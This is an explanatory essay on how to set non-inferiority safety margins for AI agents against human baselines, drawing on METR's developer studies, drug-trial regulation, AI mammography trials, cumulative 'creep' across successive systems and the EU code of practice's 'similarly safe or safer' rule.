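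The result applied to the tools of early 2025, and METR began a larger experiment that August, with 57 developers, 10 of them from the original study, and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) that the design no longer worked. In the raw results, the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) wrongly describes the estimate for the original developers as essentially unchanged. It went from a slowdown to a speed-up of about the same size, although both new intervals include zero.

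METR (2026) considers these numbers very weak evidence because too many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and it believes the true speed-up is probably larger.

### The vanishing unaided control group

The METR experiment required developers to do about half of their tasks without AI, and some declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some were also less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those. A participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

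If developers hold back the tasks that AI speeds up most, a study will underestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI cuts 60 of them to 9 hours each and the other 40 to 4 hours each, saving 30% of the total time. If the developer submits all of the 9-hour tasks but only 10 of the 4-hour tasks to the study, the measured saving falls to 17%. Random assignment can't correct this, because the missing tasks never enter the experiment.

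The same problem can distort a safety bar. Suppose half of database engineers still practise without AI and cause 8 harmful errors per 10,000 changes when they work unaided. The other half have come to depend on their assistants and would cause 14 without them, so the average unaided rate is 11. If everyone in the dependent half refuses to take part, the tester measures a rate of 8. An agent with a rate of 9 then looks 13% more dangerous than unaided engineers, although it is 18% safer than their true average. If the best engineers refuse instead, the bias goes the other way. The tester usually can't tell which way the results are biased, because there are no unaided results for the people who refused.

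Missing tasks may distort measurements of harm even more. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in the 2025 study described not wanting to risk being assigned "no AI" for tasks that felt important or daunting. Mistakes on those tasks would probably do the most damage, so leaving them out could make the measured rate of harm too low both with and without AI.

Trials that require some people to work without AI resemble migraine trials in which patients on placebo go without an effective drug, except that here the participants themselves object. Paying them more would help for a while. METR has suggested running shorter, more intensive experiments and giving everyone the same fixed task. It has also considered assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI, which would stop people from picking their tasks but give them even more reason to refuse.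 In its survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) added that such trials might become increasingly expensive because finishing a task without AI takes more and more extra work. A company could instead use records from before its staff had AI, but it would have to show that the old work is comparable.

Another solution is to drop the unaided group. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

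Nobody has to work without AI in this kind of experiment, so the main reason to refuse disappears. The experiment measures how much the comparator changes when people get a better model, which is what a regulator who has chosen an AI-assisted comparator needs to know. It can't show how much AI helps compared with no AI, but that regulator doesn't need this comparison. A version for safety would count harmful errors instead of hours, and would need far more participants because such errors are rare.

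In a METR survey run from February to April 2026, the median worker reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged themselves in 2025, reported the smallest gains in value. Even if every answer were accurate, the survey would not show how often people who use AI cause harm.

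### Faster work and more faults

Evidence on the quality of AI-assisted software is less encouraging than evidence on speed. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, and used those differences to estimate the tools' effects. Coding agents made programmers more productive, but code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Reviewers may be finding more faults because the code has more of them or because they check machine-written code more closely, but in either case safety now depends more on the reviewer.

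*Vibe Coding* cites figures from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Bugs per developer and incidents per pull request (a proposed change to the code) grew several times faster than individual productivity. Bugs per developer would rise even with equally good code if each developer wrote more of it. Higher output is a weaker explanation for the rise in incidents per pull request, which is close to a rate of harm per change. But changes may also have become larger, and the figures don't come from an experiment, so they can't show that AI caused the increase.

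If AI assistance made people perform worse, the assisted comparator would be the more lenient one. Suppose AI assistants raised the database engineers' error rate from 10 to 12 per 10,000 changes instead of lowering it to 5. An agent with a rate of 8 would then pass whether it was compared with assisted or unassisted engineers, and a company that switched to an assisted comparator to be stricter would have loosened its standard.

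### Where a measured assisted baseline exists

A bar based on assisted people needs their rate of harm, and researchers have rarely measured it.

| Task | What researchers have measured with AI assistance | Is the assisted rate of harm known? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading mammograms | Cancers found at and between screenings, in a randomised trial | Yes, for the software and staffing in the trial |
| Colonoscopy | Examinations that find a growth | No, because later cancers and deaths are unknown |
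| Diagnosis and treatment with language models | Scores on written cases | No |
| Open-source programming | Time per task | No |
| Programming in companies | Revisions, bugs and incidents, without random assignment | Only roughly |

For mammography, a regulator could set a threshold today based on how people perform with AI, and would mainly have to decide how often to update it. For most other work, "as safe as a person with AI" has not yet been given a number. It is also uncertain whether AI assistance raises or lowers the rate of harmful errors, so a regulator can't just tighten the unaided rate by some plausible percentage. Someone has to count the harmful errors that people make with their usual tools, preferably while the agent is doing comparable work. Few people would refuse to take part in that study, since they would work as they normally do.

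## How much worse than people may an agent be?

Suppose the database company has measured how often its assisted engineers cause harm, and requires an agent to be "at least as safe". If the company demands evidence that the agent is no worse at all, the agent has to be demonstrably safer, and one that is exactly as safe as the engineers will fail about 97.5% of the time. With a non-inferiority margin, the company only needs evidence that the agent's true rate of harm exceeds the engineers' by less than the margin.

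### How a non-inferiority test works

The company first chooses the margin. Say it decides that a risk ratio of 1.5 or more would be unacceptable. Assisted engineers cause 5 harmful errors per 10,000 changes, so the agent's rate has to be below 7.5. The tester then assumes the worst and looks for evidence against it:

- Null hypothesis: the true risk ratio is 1.5 or more, so the agent is unacceptably worse.
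- Alternative hypothesis: the true risk ratio is below 1.5.

The tester counts harmful errors by the agent and by people, then calculates the ratio of agent errors to human errors and its 95% confidence interval. The agent passes if the upper bound of that interval is below 1.5. An agent whose true ratio is exactly 1.5 has a 2.5% chance of passing.

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference between the agent and people, so a company that collects little data can easily fail to find one. A non-inferiority test assumes the agent is worse by more than the allowed margin until the data show otherwise. If there is too little data, the confidence interval is wide and the agent fails.

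This protection disappears if the company picks the margin after seeing the results. Suppose the tester finds 50 harmful errors in 100,000 changes on each side, which gives an interval of 0.68 to 1.48. A company without a margin could then choose 1.5 and announce a pass, or choose 1.7 if the agent had caused 55 errors. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) strongly discourages changing a margin afterwards. The agency also rarely accepts a switch to non-inferiority when a trial was meant to show that a drug is better.

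### A worse agent can pass

The table shows five invented results for a margin of 1.5. The engineers' measured rate is always 5 per 10,000.

| Changes in each group | Harmful errors (agent, engineers) | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Does the agent pass? | Is one side shown to be safer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 380, 500 | 0.76 | 0.67 to 0.87 | Yes | The agent |
| 1,000,000 | 500, 500 | 1.00 | 0.88 to 1.13 | Yes | No |
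| 1,000,000 | 600, 500 | 1.20 | 1.07 to 1.35 | Yes | The engineers |
| 60,000 | 30, 30 | 1.00 | 0.60 to 1.66 | No | No |
| 100,000 | 80, 50 | 1.60 | 1.12 to 2.28 | No | The engineers |

In the third row, the whole interval is between 1 and 1.5, so the agent is worse than the engineers but still passes. Schumi and Wittes explain that a product can be both "inferior" and "non-inferior", because "non-inferior" only means "not unacceptably worse". More testing doesn't remove the contradiction, because if the true ratio is 1.2, a large enough test will almost certainly give both verdicts.

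A company that calls this agent "non-inferior to engineers" is using the term correctly, but most customers will think it means "as safe as engineers". Publishing the ratio and its interval alongside the verdict would make the difference clear.

The agent in the fourth row does exactly as well as the engineers and still fails, because 60,000 changes are too few to rule out a ratio of 1.5.

### M1 and M2

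So far the margin of 1.5 has been arbitrary. In the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the American drug regulator derives margins from how much good the comparator does. A trial that compares a new drug with an established one often has no placebo group, so it can't show directly that the new drug works. The FDA therefore uses two margins:

- M1 is the established drug's whole benefit over no treatment. A new drug that falls short by less than M1 does at least some good.
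- M2 is the largest part of that benefit that patients could acceptably lose. Setting it takes clinical judgement, and it can never exceed M1.

The FDA illustrates this with reteplase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack. In earlier trials, an older drug, streptokinase, had lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with placebo, with a lower confidence bound of 2.1. The FDA cautiously used the lower bound as M1. It decided that a new drug should lose no more than half of this benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out a larger increase in the death rate, and the FDA approved the drug.

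For the database company, engineers without AI correspond to the untreated patients, and AI assistance corresponds to the established drug. Assistance prevents 5 errors per 10,000 changes, so M1 is 5. An agent that makes fewer than 10 errors per 10,000 changes is safer than unaided engineers. If the company wants to preserve half the benefit of assistance, M2 is 2.5 and the limit is 7.5 errors. The agent makes 8, so it preserves only 40% of the benefit (2 errors prevented instead of 5) and exceeds the limit.

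The blood thinner ximelagatran failed this kind of comparison in a trial against warfarin for preventing strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. The risk ratio was 1.39, with an interval of 0.91 to 2.12. The interval includes 1, so the difference was not significant by a conventional test. But six earlier trials implied that patients taking nothing might have only 1.9 times the risk of those on warfarin, which sets M1 at 1.9. The upper bound of 2.12 was above M1, so the trial had not even shown that ximelagatran was better than no treatment.

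The FDA set M2 in that example by halving warfarin's effect on a logarithmic scale, which gave a ratio of 1.38. The same method would give the database agent a ratio of 1.41 and a limit of 7.1 instead of 7.5. A rule to preserve half the benefit therefore needs to specify the scale.

Preserving half the benefit is also a convention. The FDA acknowledges that it is common partly because preserving more would require impractically large trials. The EMA objects that a fraction alone doesn't justify a margin, because half of a large benefit may be far too much to lose. If unaided engineers caused 45 errors per 10,000 and assistance cut this to 5, preserving half the benefit would allow an agent to cause 25, five times as many as the assisted engineers it replaces.

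A bigger obstacle for AI is that M1 has to come from evidence. The FDA describes six large trials of aspirin after heart attacks. Five suggested that aspirin reduced deaths, but the largest found slightly more deaths with aspirin than with placebo, and the combined result was inconclusive. The FDA concluded that a trial could not use aspirin as the comparator to show that a new drug prevents deaths. Most work that people do with AI is in a similar or worse position, because hardly anyone has measured whether assistance reduces harm. Until someone establishes that benefit, a company can't set a margin that preserves half of it.

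### Fixed margins and synthesis

Even when there is evidence that assistance helps, the size of the benefit is uncertain. Suppose an earlier study found 150 harmful errors in 150,000 unaided changes and 75 in 150,000 assisted ones. Assistance prevented 5 errors per 10,000 changes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 7.

With the fixed-margin method, the company uses the lower end of this interval, 3, as M1. The margin is half of that, 1.5, so the agent's limit falls from 7.5 to 6.5 per 10,000. Suppose a new agent then causes 420 harmful errors in 700,000 changes, while assisted engineers cause 350 in the same number. The agent's rate is 1 per 10,000 higher, with an interval of 0.2 to 1.8. The agent fails because the upper bound exceeds the margin of 1.5.

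Under the synthesis method, the company chooses what fraction of the benefit to preserve, rather than a margin in errors per 10,000, and analyses both studies together. Half the estimated benefit is 2.5 errors per 10,000, and the agent's shortfall is 1, which is 1.5 below that limit. The 95% interval for this difference is about 0.25 to 2.75, entirely above zero, so the same agent passes.

The methods disagree because they treat uncertainty differently. A standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance. Here it is 0.4 for the agent's shortfall and 0.5 for half the benefit of assistance. The fixed-margin method in effect adds them:

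0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9

The synthesis method combines them as independent errors, which partly cancel out:

√(0.4² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.64

Synthesis therefore needs less data, but it is less reliable if the constancy assumption fails and AI assistance no longer prevents as many errors as it did in the earlier study. The FDA generally wants the fixed-margin method for showing that a drug works at all, and accepts synthesis for checking M2. The EMA notes that only a fixed margin allows a judgement about how much loss is acceptable in practice. A fixed margin is therefore better for agents too, because customers and regulators can see before the test how many additional errors they are being asked to accept.

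### Margins for safety

The FDA's guidance is about benefits and explicitly makes no recommendations on using non-inferiority trials to evaluate safety. In the database example, benefit and safety coincide because the benefit of AI assistance is that it prevents harm. But M1 matters less for safety, because it is used to test whether a drug does any good, whereas a company deploying an agent needs to know whether the additional harm is acceptable.

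The EMA draft briefly covers safety, defining non-inferior safety as showing that a treatment doesn't cause an unacceptably large increase in the risk of a harmful reaction. The margin should come from a clinical judgement, such as how much additional risk is acceptable, rather than from a fraction of some earlier benefit. The comparator should usually be the best available treatment. For agents, this suggests a comparison with AI-assisted engineers wherever the assistance has made engineers safer. The company would then have to state directly how many additional harmful errors it would accept.

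### Absolute and ratio margins

Suppose the company accepts 2 additional errors per 10,000 changes. If it compares the agent with unaided engineers, who cause 10, the limit is 12, which is a risk ratio of 1.2. If it compares the agent with assisted engineers, who cause 5, the limit is 7 and the ratio is 1.4. The absolute margin is the same, but the agent may now cause 40% more errors than the engineers it is compared with, instead of 20%.

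If the company instead fixes the ratio at 1.2, the limit is 12 against unaided engineers and 6 against assisted ones. An agent with a rate of 6.5 would meet the absolute margin against assisted engineers but fail the ratio margin. As people get safer, an absolute margin becomes more lenient relative to their rate, while a ratio margin shrinks in proportion to it.

The FDA faced this problem with heart attack drugs. Death rates were falling even among patients on placebo, so a drug that prevented a constant share of deaths prevented fewer deaths per hundred patients. The older drugs' assumed benefit (M1) of 2.1 percentage points might have come to exceed their real benefit. For a later drug, tenecteplase, the FDA therefore set a margin of 1.14 for the ratio of its death rate to the older drug's. The upper confidence bound for that ratio was 1.10, and the FDA approved tenecteplase.

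Ratio margins have the opposite weakness when the work is dangerous. Unaided engineers caused 55 errors per 10,000 on the company's most difficult changes, so a ratio of 1.2 would allow an agent 66, while an absolute margin of 2 would allow 57. The absolute margin also makes the added harm easy to calculate, since over a million changes a year it permits 200 more harmful errors.

The company could set both margins and require the agent to meet the stricter one. With these figures, the ratio would apply when the comparator's rate is below 10, and the absolute margin would apply above that. At very low rates, though, a ratio of 1.2 allows so few extra errors that only a very large test could confirm that an agent meets it.

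### Why careless testing favours the agent

A non-inferiority test is informative only if it can detect a real difference, a property called assay sensitivity. Sloppy work tends to hide differences between treatments. A company trying to show that its drug is better therefore has a reason to be careful, but in a non-inferiority trial sloppy work helps the company by hiding the drug's shortfall. Schumi and Wittes describe an extreme case in which half of each group mistakenly receives the other group's treatment, so the groups look alike however different the treatments are.

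The table shows how smaller faults could affect the database test. The true rates are 8 for the agent and 5 for assisted engineers. The agent should fail both an absolute margin of 2.5 and a ratio margin of 1.5.

| Fault in the test | Agent's measured rate | Engineers' measured rate | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 30% of the changes in each group really belong to the other | 7.1 | 5.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
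| Reviewers miss half of all harmful errors | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Reviewers wrongly record 10 additional errors per 10,000 changes | 18 | 15 | 3 | 1.2 |

Given enough data, mixing up the changes lets the agent pass both the absolute margin and the ratio margin. Missed errors let it pass only the absolute margin, and false alarms let it pass only the ratio margin. Even though the reviewers treat the agent and the engineers equally, using both margins would therefore catch missed errors and false alarms, but not mixed-up changes.

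The most direct way to check the test is to add a third group that should do worse. The EMA considers a trial with the new drug, the established drug and a placebo scientifically ideal, though often hard to justify ethically. The equivalent here would be to add a group of engineers working without AI. If the test shows no difference between them and assisted engineers, who cause half as many errors, it can't be trusted to detect a worse agent. But METR's experience suggests that many engineers would refuse to join the group without AI. The tester could instead plant known errors in some changes and count how many the reviewers find.

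When a trial has no placebo group, the EMA expects companies to compare the established drug's results with its results in earlier trials. A similar comparison in the database test would help show whether reviewers are missing errors. If assisted engineers who normally cause 5 errors per 10,000 appear to cause only 2.5, either they have improved or the reviewers are missing half the errors.

Missing data can also make a bad agent look better than it is. If the agent crashes during some changes and leaves no record, leaving those changes out of the analysis may remove its worst failures. As one remedy, the FDA suggests filling in missing results on the assumption that the new product is inferior.

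### AI reading mammograms alone

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) used a non-inferiority margin to evaluate AI in ordinary hospital work. The study, ScreenTrustCAD, included 55,581 women screened at a Stockholm hospital between April 2021 and June 2022. Two radiologists and an AI system read every mammogram independently. If any of the three flagged something suspicious, two radiologists who could see the AI's findings discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

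Because the researchers knew who had flagged each mammogram, they could work out what would have happened with different combinations of readers.

| First readers | Cancers found | Women recalled who had no cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | 1,379 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 | 1,295 |
| AI alone | 246 | 615 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 | 1,447 |

The margin was a 15% relative reduction in the number of cancers found. It came from an earlier finding that the least sensitive quarter of radiologists were 15% less sensitive than the most sensitive quarter. So the allowed shortfall was about as large as a difference between radiologists that patients already face without knowing it. This comparison is a sensible way to put a margin in context, but it doesn't show that the difference is acceptable, since a hospital might prefer to train its weaker radiologists.

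AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, with an interval of 93% to 104%, and easily met the margin. It found 94% as many as one radiologist with AI. Dembrower and colleagues did not test this second comparison against the margin, but their counts give an interval of roughly 91% to 97%. Every cancer that the AI flagged also counts for the pair, so the radiologist caught the pair's other 15 cancers and the AI missed them. AI alone is therefore worse than a radiologist with AI at finding cancers, yet would still be non-inferior by the study's margin, like the agent in the third row of the first table.

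The 15% margin would also allow 35% more missed cancers, under the researchers' planning assumption that screening finds 70% of cancers. A 15% relative reduction would lower detection to 59.5% and raise the share of missed cancers from 30% to 40.5%. If missed cancers are the harm, the margin corresponds to a risk ratio of 1.35. In the randomised Swedish trial, Gommers and colleagues set the 20% margin on cancers that appeared between screenings, which is closer to a direct limit on harm.

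ScreenTrustCAD can't show how many cancers all three readers missed, because only women with a suspicious mammogram had further tests. It also didn't test a fully independent agent, because radiologists would still have discussed the mammograms of the 3,162 women the AI flagged. But the other 52,419 women, 94% of the total, would have received the all-clear without a radiologist looking at their images.

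A more recent Spanish trial, published in March 2026, gave AI a narrower role. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes the strategy, in which AI alone cleared low-risk mammograms, about two-thirds of the total, and radiologists read the rest with AI support. The trial included 31,301 women, according to cancer.fr, and compared this strategy with standard reading by two radiologists. The AI strategy found 15% more cancers but also recalled nearly 15% more women. These results are for the whole strategy, so the extra cancers radiologists found with AI support could outnumber any cancers the AI missed when it worked alone.

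*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, concludes that the evidence needed to support replacing radiologists with autonomous AI "has not been produced." AI accuracy varied so much between studies that the review recommends testing a system locally before using it. A pass in Stockholm is therefore weak evidence that the same software would pass elsewhere, with different equipment and patients.

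### What could justify a margin above zero?

An agent might be cheaper or faster than engineers, or available when they aren't. But not all of these advantages call for a margin.

Speed matters for safety when delay is dangerous. Suppose assisted engineers take three days longer than the agent to install a security fix, and attackers exploit the delay in 3 of every 10,000 cases. Including those cases, the engineers' option causes 8 harmful events per 10,000, the same as the agent's. Counting all the harm on both sides therefore gives the agent full credit for its speed without a margin. Access usually changes what the agent should be compared with. At night the alternative is an unaided junior engineer with an error rate of 14 per 10,000, so the agent is already safer. Widening the margin as well would count the same advantage twice.

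Saving money, by contrast, doesn't prevent errors, so it can justify a margin only if someone decides how much money avoiding an additional error is worth. The largest margin that breaks even is the saving per change divided by the cost of a harmful error. If the agent saves $4 per change and a harmful error costs $20,000 on average, that margin is 2 errors per 10,000 changes. The agent causes 3 more per 10,000 than assisted engineers do, so it isn't worth using during the day. The calculation works poorly for harms that money can't repair, and the FDA generally wants stricter margins when failure is irreversible, as with death.

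The two drug regulators disagree about when to take other advantages into account. The FDA allows a wider margin for a drug that is safer or easier to tolerate than existing ones. The EMA does not let companies widen a margin for advantages they only assume when planning a trial. Companies should first demonstrate the advantage, and the regulator can then weigh it against the loss. The EMA's rule suits AI better because people can badly misjudge AI's benefits, as the developers in METR's 2025 study did.

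### Who should set it?

Setting a margin requires judgement whatever formula is used, and the people who set margins have often been vague about how they decide. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, drug companies complained that the FDA's draft defined M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively", but the final version offered no new definition. Julious (2011), in *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting*, contrasts the American approach, based on superiority to placebo, with a European proposal to survey experts, and suggests combining data with expert opinion. Schumi and Wittes add that patients could say how much effectiveness they would give up for a more convenient drug, but doubt that regulators would accept such answers without supporting data.

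In ScreenTrustCAD, a group of radiologists and statisticians, including three of the study's authors, agreed on the margin. They understood the evidence well, but the women being screened had the most at stake. Compared with one radiologist working with AI, AI alone found 15 fewer cancers and spared 680 women an unnecessary recall, or about 45 women for each additional cancer missed. Radiologists can estimate those numbers, but they have no special authority to decide whether the trade-off is worth it.

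The company using the database agent should not set the margin alone, because it keeps the savings while its customers bear the risk of losing data. Customers could agree to a margin in their contracts if they knew the expected number of additional errors and shared in the savings. Where the people at risk have no contract and can't easily refuse, as with pedestrians around a driverless car, a regulator has to set the margin for them. The regulator should also limit the total shortfall across successive systems, because small losses can add up (creep) when each new agent only has to be nearly as safe as the last.

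## What happens when each new system is judged against the last?

A regulator might approve drug B because it is only slightly worse than drug A, and later approve drug C because it is only slightly worse than drug B. If nobody compares C with A, patients can end up with a drug that the regulator would have rejected at the start. Statisticians call this loss bio-creep. Lev and colleagues consider it a real risk in migraine prevention, where several similar drugs already compete. A trial that compares B with A but has no placebo group can't confirm that A still worked as well as it once did, so small losses may go unnoticed from one drug to the next.

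Imagine that 100 of every 10,000 patients on drug A die, and that the regulator accepts any new drug whose death rate is less than 1.2 times that of the drug before it. The table shows what happens if every new drug is right at the limit.

| Drug | Compared with | Deaths per 10,000 patients | Ratio to drug A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 100 | 1.00 |
| B | A | 120 | 1.20 |
| C | B | 144 | 1.44 |
| D | C | 173 | 1.73 |
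| E | D | 207 | 2.07 |
| F | E | 249 | 2.49 |

If each drug's death rate is 20% higher than the last one's, about 2.5 times as many patients die after five steps (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49). With a margin of 1.5, three steps would more than triple the death rate. An absolute margin of 20 additional deaths per 10,000 raises the rate more slowly because the steps add instead of multiplying. Five steps would take it from 100 to 200 per 10,000.

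### Why this is a worst case

The death rate reaches 2.5 times its original level only if every new drug is as bad as the margin allows and still passes. A drug exactly at the limit has a 2.5% chance of passing, so the chance of five in a row passing is about 1 in 100 million. Drugs that are only a little worse pass more easily but do less damage. Some new drugs are better than the ones they replace, which makes up for earlier losses.

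A larger test lets an agent pass with an error rate closer to the limit. Suppose the database company uses a margin of 1.2 and a comparator that causes 5 harmful errors per 10,000 changes. With 1 million changes on each side, an agent that is 6% worse has about an even chance of passing, and five steps of that size raise the error rate by a third. With 10 million changes on each side, an agent that is 16% worse has the same chance, and five such steps more than double the error rate. Larger tests therefore don't prevent creep, even though their verdicts are more reliable.

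A developer can also get a bad agent through the test by trying many versions. If it tests 20 versions that are all exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Few drug companies could afford 20 large trials of nearly identical drugs, but 20 versions of an agent are cheap to produce. A regulator would therefore need to know about the failed tests as well as the successful one.

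2.5 is not a strict ceiling either, because a drug that is worse by more than the margin occasionally passes and becomes the comparator for the next one. Careless trials make this more likely. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (2020), if 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring a drug non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

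### Does creep happen in medicine?

The available evidence suggests that creep is not a general trend. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, searched an American register for non-inferiority trials from between 2000 and 2007, and obtained final results for 63 of the 74 completed trials. On average, the new treatments did better than the established ones, which the researchers had not expected. They concluded that creep was "not imminent, at least on average". Their conference abstract doesn't report the size of this advantage.

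Any degradation across successive medical treatments was probably small. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) cites an analysis of 170 trials published between 1991 and 2008, in which the average difference between new and established treatments was about zero. The average was also close to zero in their own group's analysis of registered trials.

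The same paper contains a much more alarming figure. Gladstone and Vach collected the margins of 174 trials and calculated for each a "likelihood of degradation", the probability that a treatment that passes the trial is still worse than the established one. The median was 56%. But this figure comes from a simulation that assumes 69% of new treatments are worse to begin with, a share that testing lowers to 52% on average. If only half of new treatments were worse, which fits the observed averages better, testing would lower the share to 36%. The simulation therefore shows that typical margins filter out worse treatments only weakly, and medicine has avoided general decline largely because the treatments entering these trials were about as good as the old ones.

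An average near zero across all of medicine could also hide a field in which treatments have become more dangerous. Suppose each new treatment in a field is equally likely to multiply the risk by 1.1 or divide it by 1.1. Over five steps the gains and losses tend to cancel out, but in 6 of the 32 possible sequences the final treatment is at least 33% more dangerous than the first.

Heart devices are a plausible place to look for an example of creep. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a 2021 review of cardiology trials, reports that trials of stents and artificial valves from different manufacturers often had ratio margins above 1.5, without clear evidence that the new device had any other advantage. The review warns of creep if manufacturers test each generation only against the previous one. Manufacturers also expected stents designed to dissolve in the body to cause fewer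 late blood clots, but the review reports that the expected advantages did not reliably appear, and in some studies these stents did worse than conventional ones.

### Anchoring the margin to the original

The standard remedy is to measure every new product against the original reference. Lev and colleagues recommend basing the margin for a new migraine drug at least partly on the placebo-controlled trials of the established one. In the example above, the regulator would limit every later drug to 120 deaths per 10,000 patients. If drug B had a rate of 110, drug C could be at most 9% worse than B, and if B had already reached 120, C could not be any worse.

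Anchoring needs a lot of data if testers can't run the original alongside the new product, because they have to multiply the results of several comparisons, and each adds uncertainty. Suppose the database company compares each new agent with the last over 1 million changes per side and finds 500 harmful errors on each side every time. The upper confidence bound on the ratio to the original is 1.13 after one comparison, 1.19 after two and 1.24 after three. The third agent therefore fails an anchored margin of 1.2, even though every agent performed as well as the one before.

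With software, a company can archive the original agent and run it beside the newest one on the same tasks. This single comparison replaces the chain of comparisons between successive versions, but it works only if the developer keeps the old model available.

Gladstone and Vach propose a different safeguard, a third margin called M3. It is narrow enough that a passing treatment is more likely than not to be at least as good as the old one, even if 69% of candidates are worse. But M3 limits how often worse treatments pass rather than how much worse they are. For trials that measure survival, it would be more lenient than the margins researchers typically use. It could supplement an anchored margin, but it doesn't limit the total loss over several generations.

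### When people and agents share a model

Creep can occur even when each agent is compared with people rather than with an earlier agent, because assisted people already work with an earlier AI system. If a poor assistant has raised engineers' error rate from 10 to 12 per 10,000 changes, a ratio margin of 1.2 allows an agent up to 14.4, which is 44% above the engineers' rate without AI. If the company then builds its next assistant on that agent, the agent's errors become part of the next human baseline.

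A less obvious problem is that an agent and an assistant that use the same AI model may make the same mistakes. Suppose the database company updates the model behind both, and the new version sometimes misidentifies old customer records as duplicates and deletes them. Engineers have learned to trust the assistant about duplicates, so they don't notice. The flaw raises both the agent's rate and the assisted engineers' rate by 10 harmful errors per 10,000 changes.

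| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided engineers, errors per 10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Assisted engineers, errors per 10,000 | 5 | 15 |
| Agent, errors per 10,000 | 8 | 18 |
| Agent's ratio to assisted engineers | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Agent's ratio to unaided engineers | 0.8 | 1.8 |

The agent now causes more than twice as many harmful errors, but with enough data it passes a ratio margin of 1.5 that it used to fail. As with reviewers' false alarms, adding the same number of extra errors to the agent and the engineers lowers the ratio between their rates but not the difference, so this agent would still fail an absolute margin of 2.5. But an agent whose rate rose from 7 to 17 would pass that margin, because its rate was within 2.5 of the engineers' both before and after.

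In this example, the reviewers recorded the additional errors, so the company could notice that both rates had risen. But if the reviewers rely on the same model, they may accept the deletions as correct. They would then record 5 and 8 errors, as before, and the shared harm would not appear in the results.

The company could look for shared flaws by giving the same changes to the agent and the assisted engineers. At error rates of 18 and 15 per 10,000, both would fail on the same change about once in 370,000 if their errors were independent. The shared flaw would make both fail on 10 of every 10,000. Some overlap is normal even without a shared flaw, because some changes are difficult for everyone, so reviewers would have to examine why both failed. They should work without AI or with a model from another developer, although models from different developers may also share flaws.

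### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

Some rules compare AI models with each other. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign as a way to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these obligations on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August.

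The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code applies to the most advanced models. For each large-scale risk, such as help with biological weapons, it lets a developer class a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any difference that would materially increase the risk. The new model's scores on tests of general and dangerous capabilities must be "lower than or equal to" the reference model's. The developer may then skip independent external evaluation for that risk and doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety report on the model.

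The case for this rule is that evaluators have limited time. A small update to a well-studied model rarely needs as much scrutiny as a much more capable model, and repeating every test would leave evaluators less time for models that might be dangerous.

The rule also allows much less creep than a margin of 1.2 does, because it permits only negligible measurement error and minor capability gains that don't materially increase the risk. However, the definition doesn't prevent a "similarly safe" model from becoming the reference for the next one, so small increases in risk could still accumulate. For example, five increases of 2% compound to about 10%. The main protection is that a new reference model must normally have been through a full risk assessment, in which the developer judged its risk acceptable in its own right. This limits the accumulated increase if the developer's standard for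 acceptable risk stays the same.

Older models are a weaker starting point. A model on the market before the code's publication can serve as a reference without a full assessment, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. In medicine, *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (2025) argues that showing two experimental treatments to be equivalent teaches researchers little if neither has good evidence behind it.

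Capability scores are also a poor guide to how often an agent makes mistakes. A less capable model is usually less useful to someone building a weapon, but it may delete the wrong records more often. The code requires developers to consider known differences in how models tend to behave, but finding unknown differences would take the kind of testing that the exemption lets developers reduce.

If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, developers have six months to find another reference or complete the checks they skipped. That is a long time if several later models depend on the same reference.

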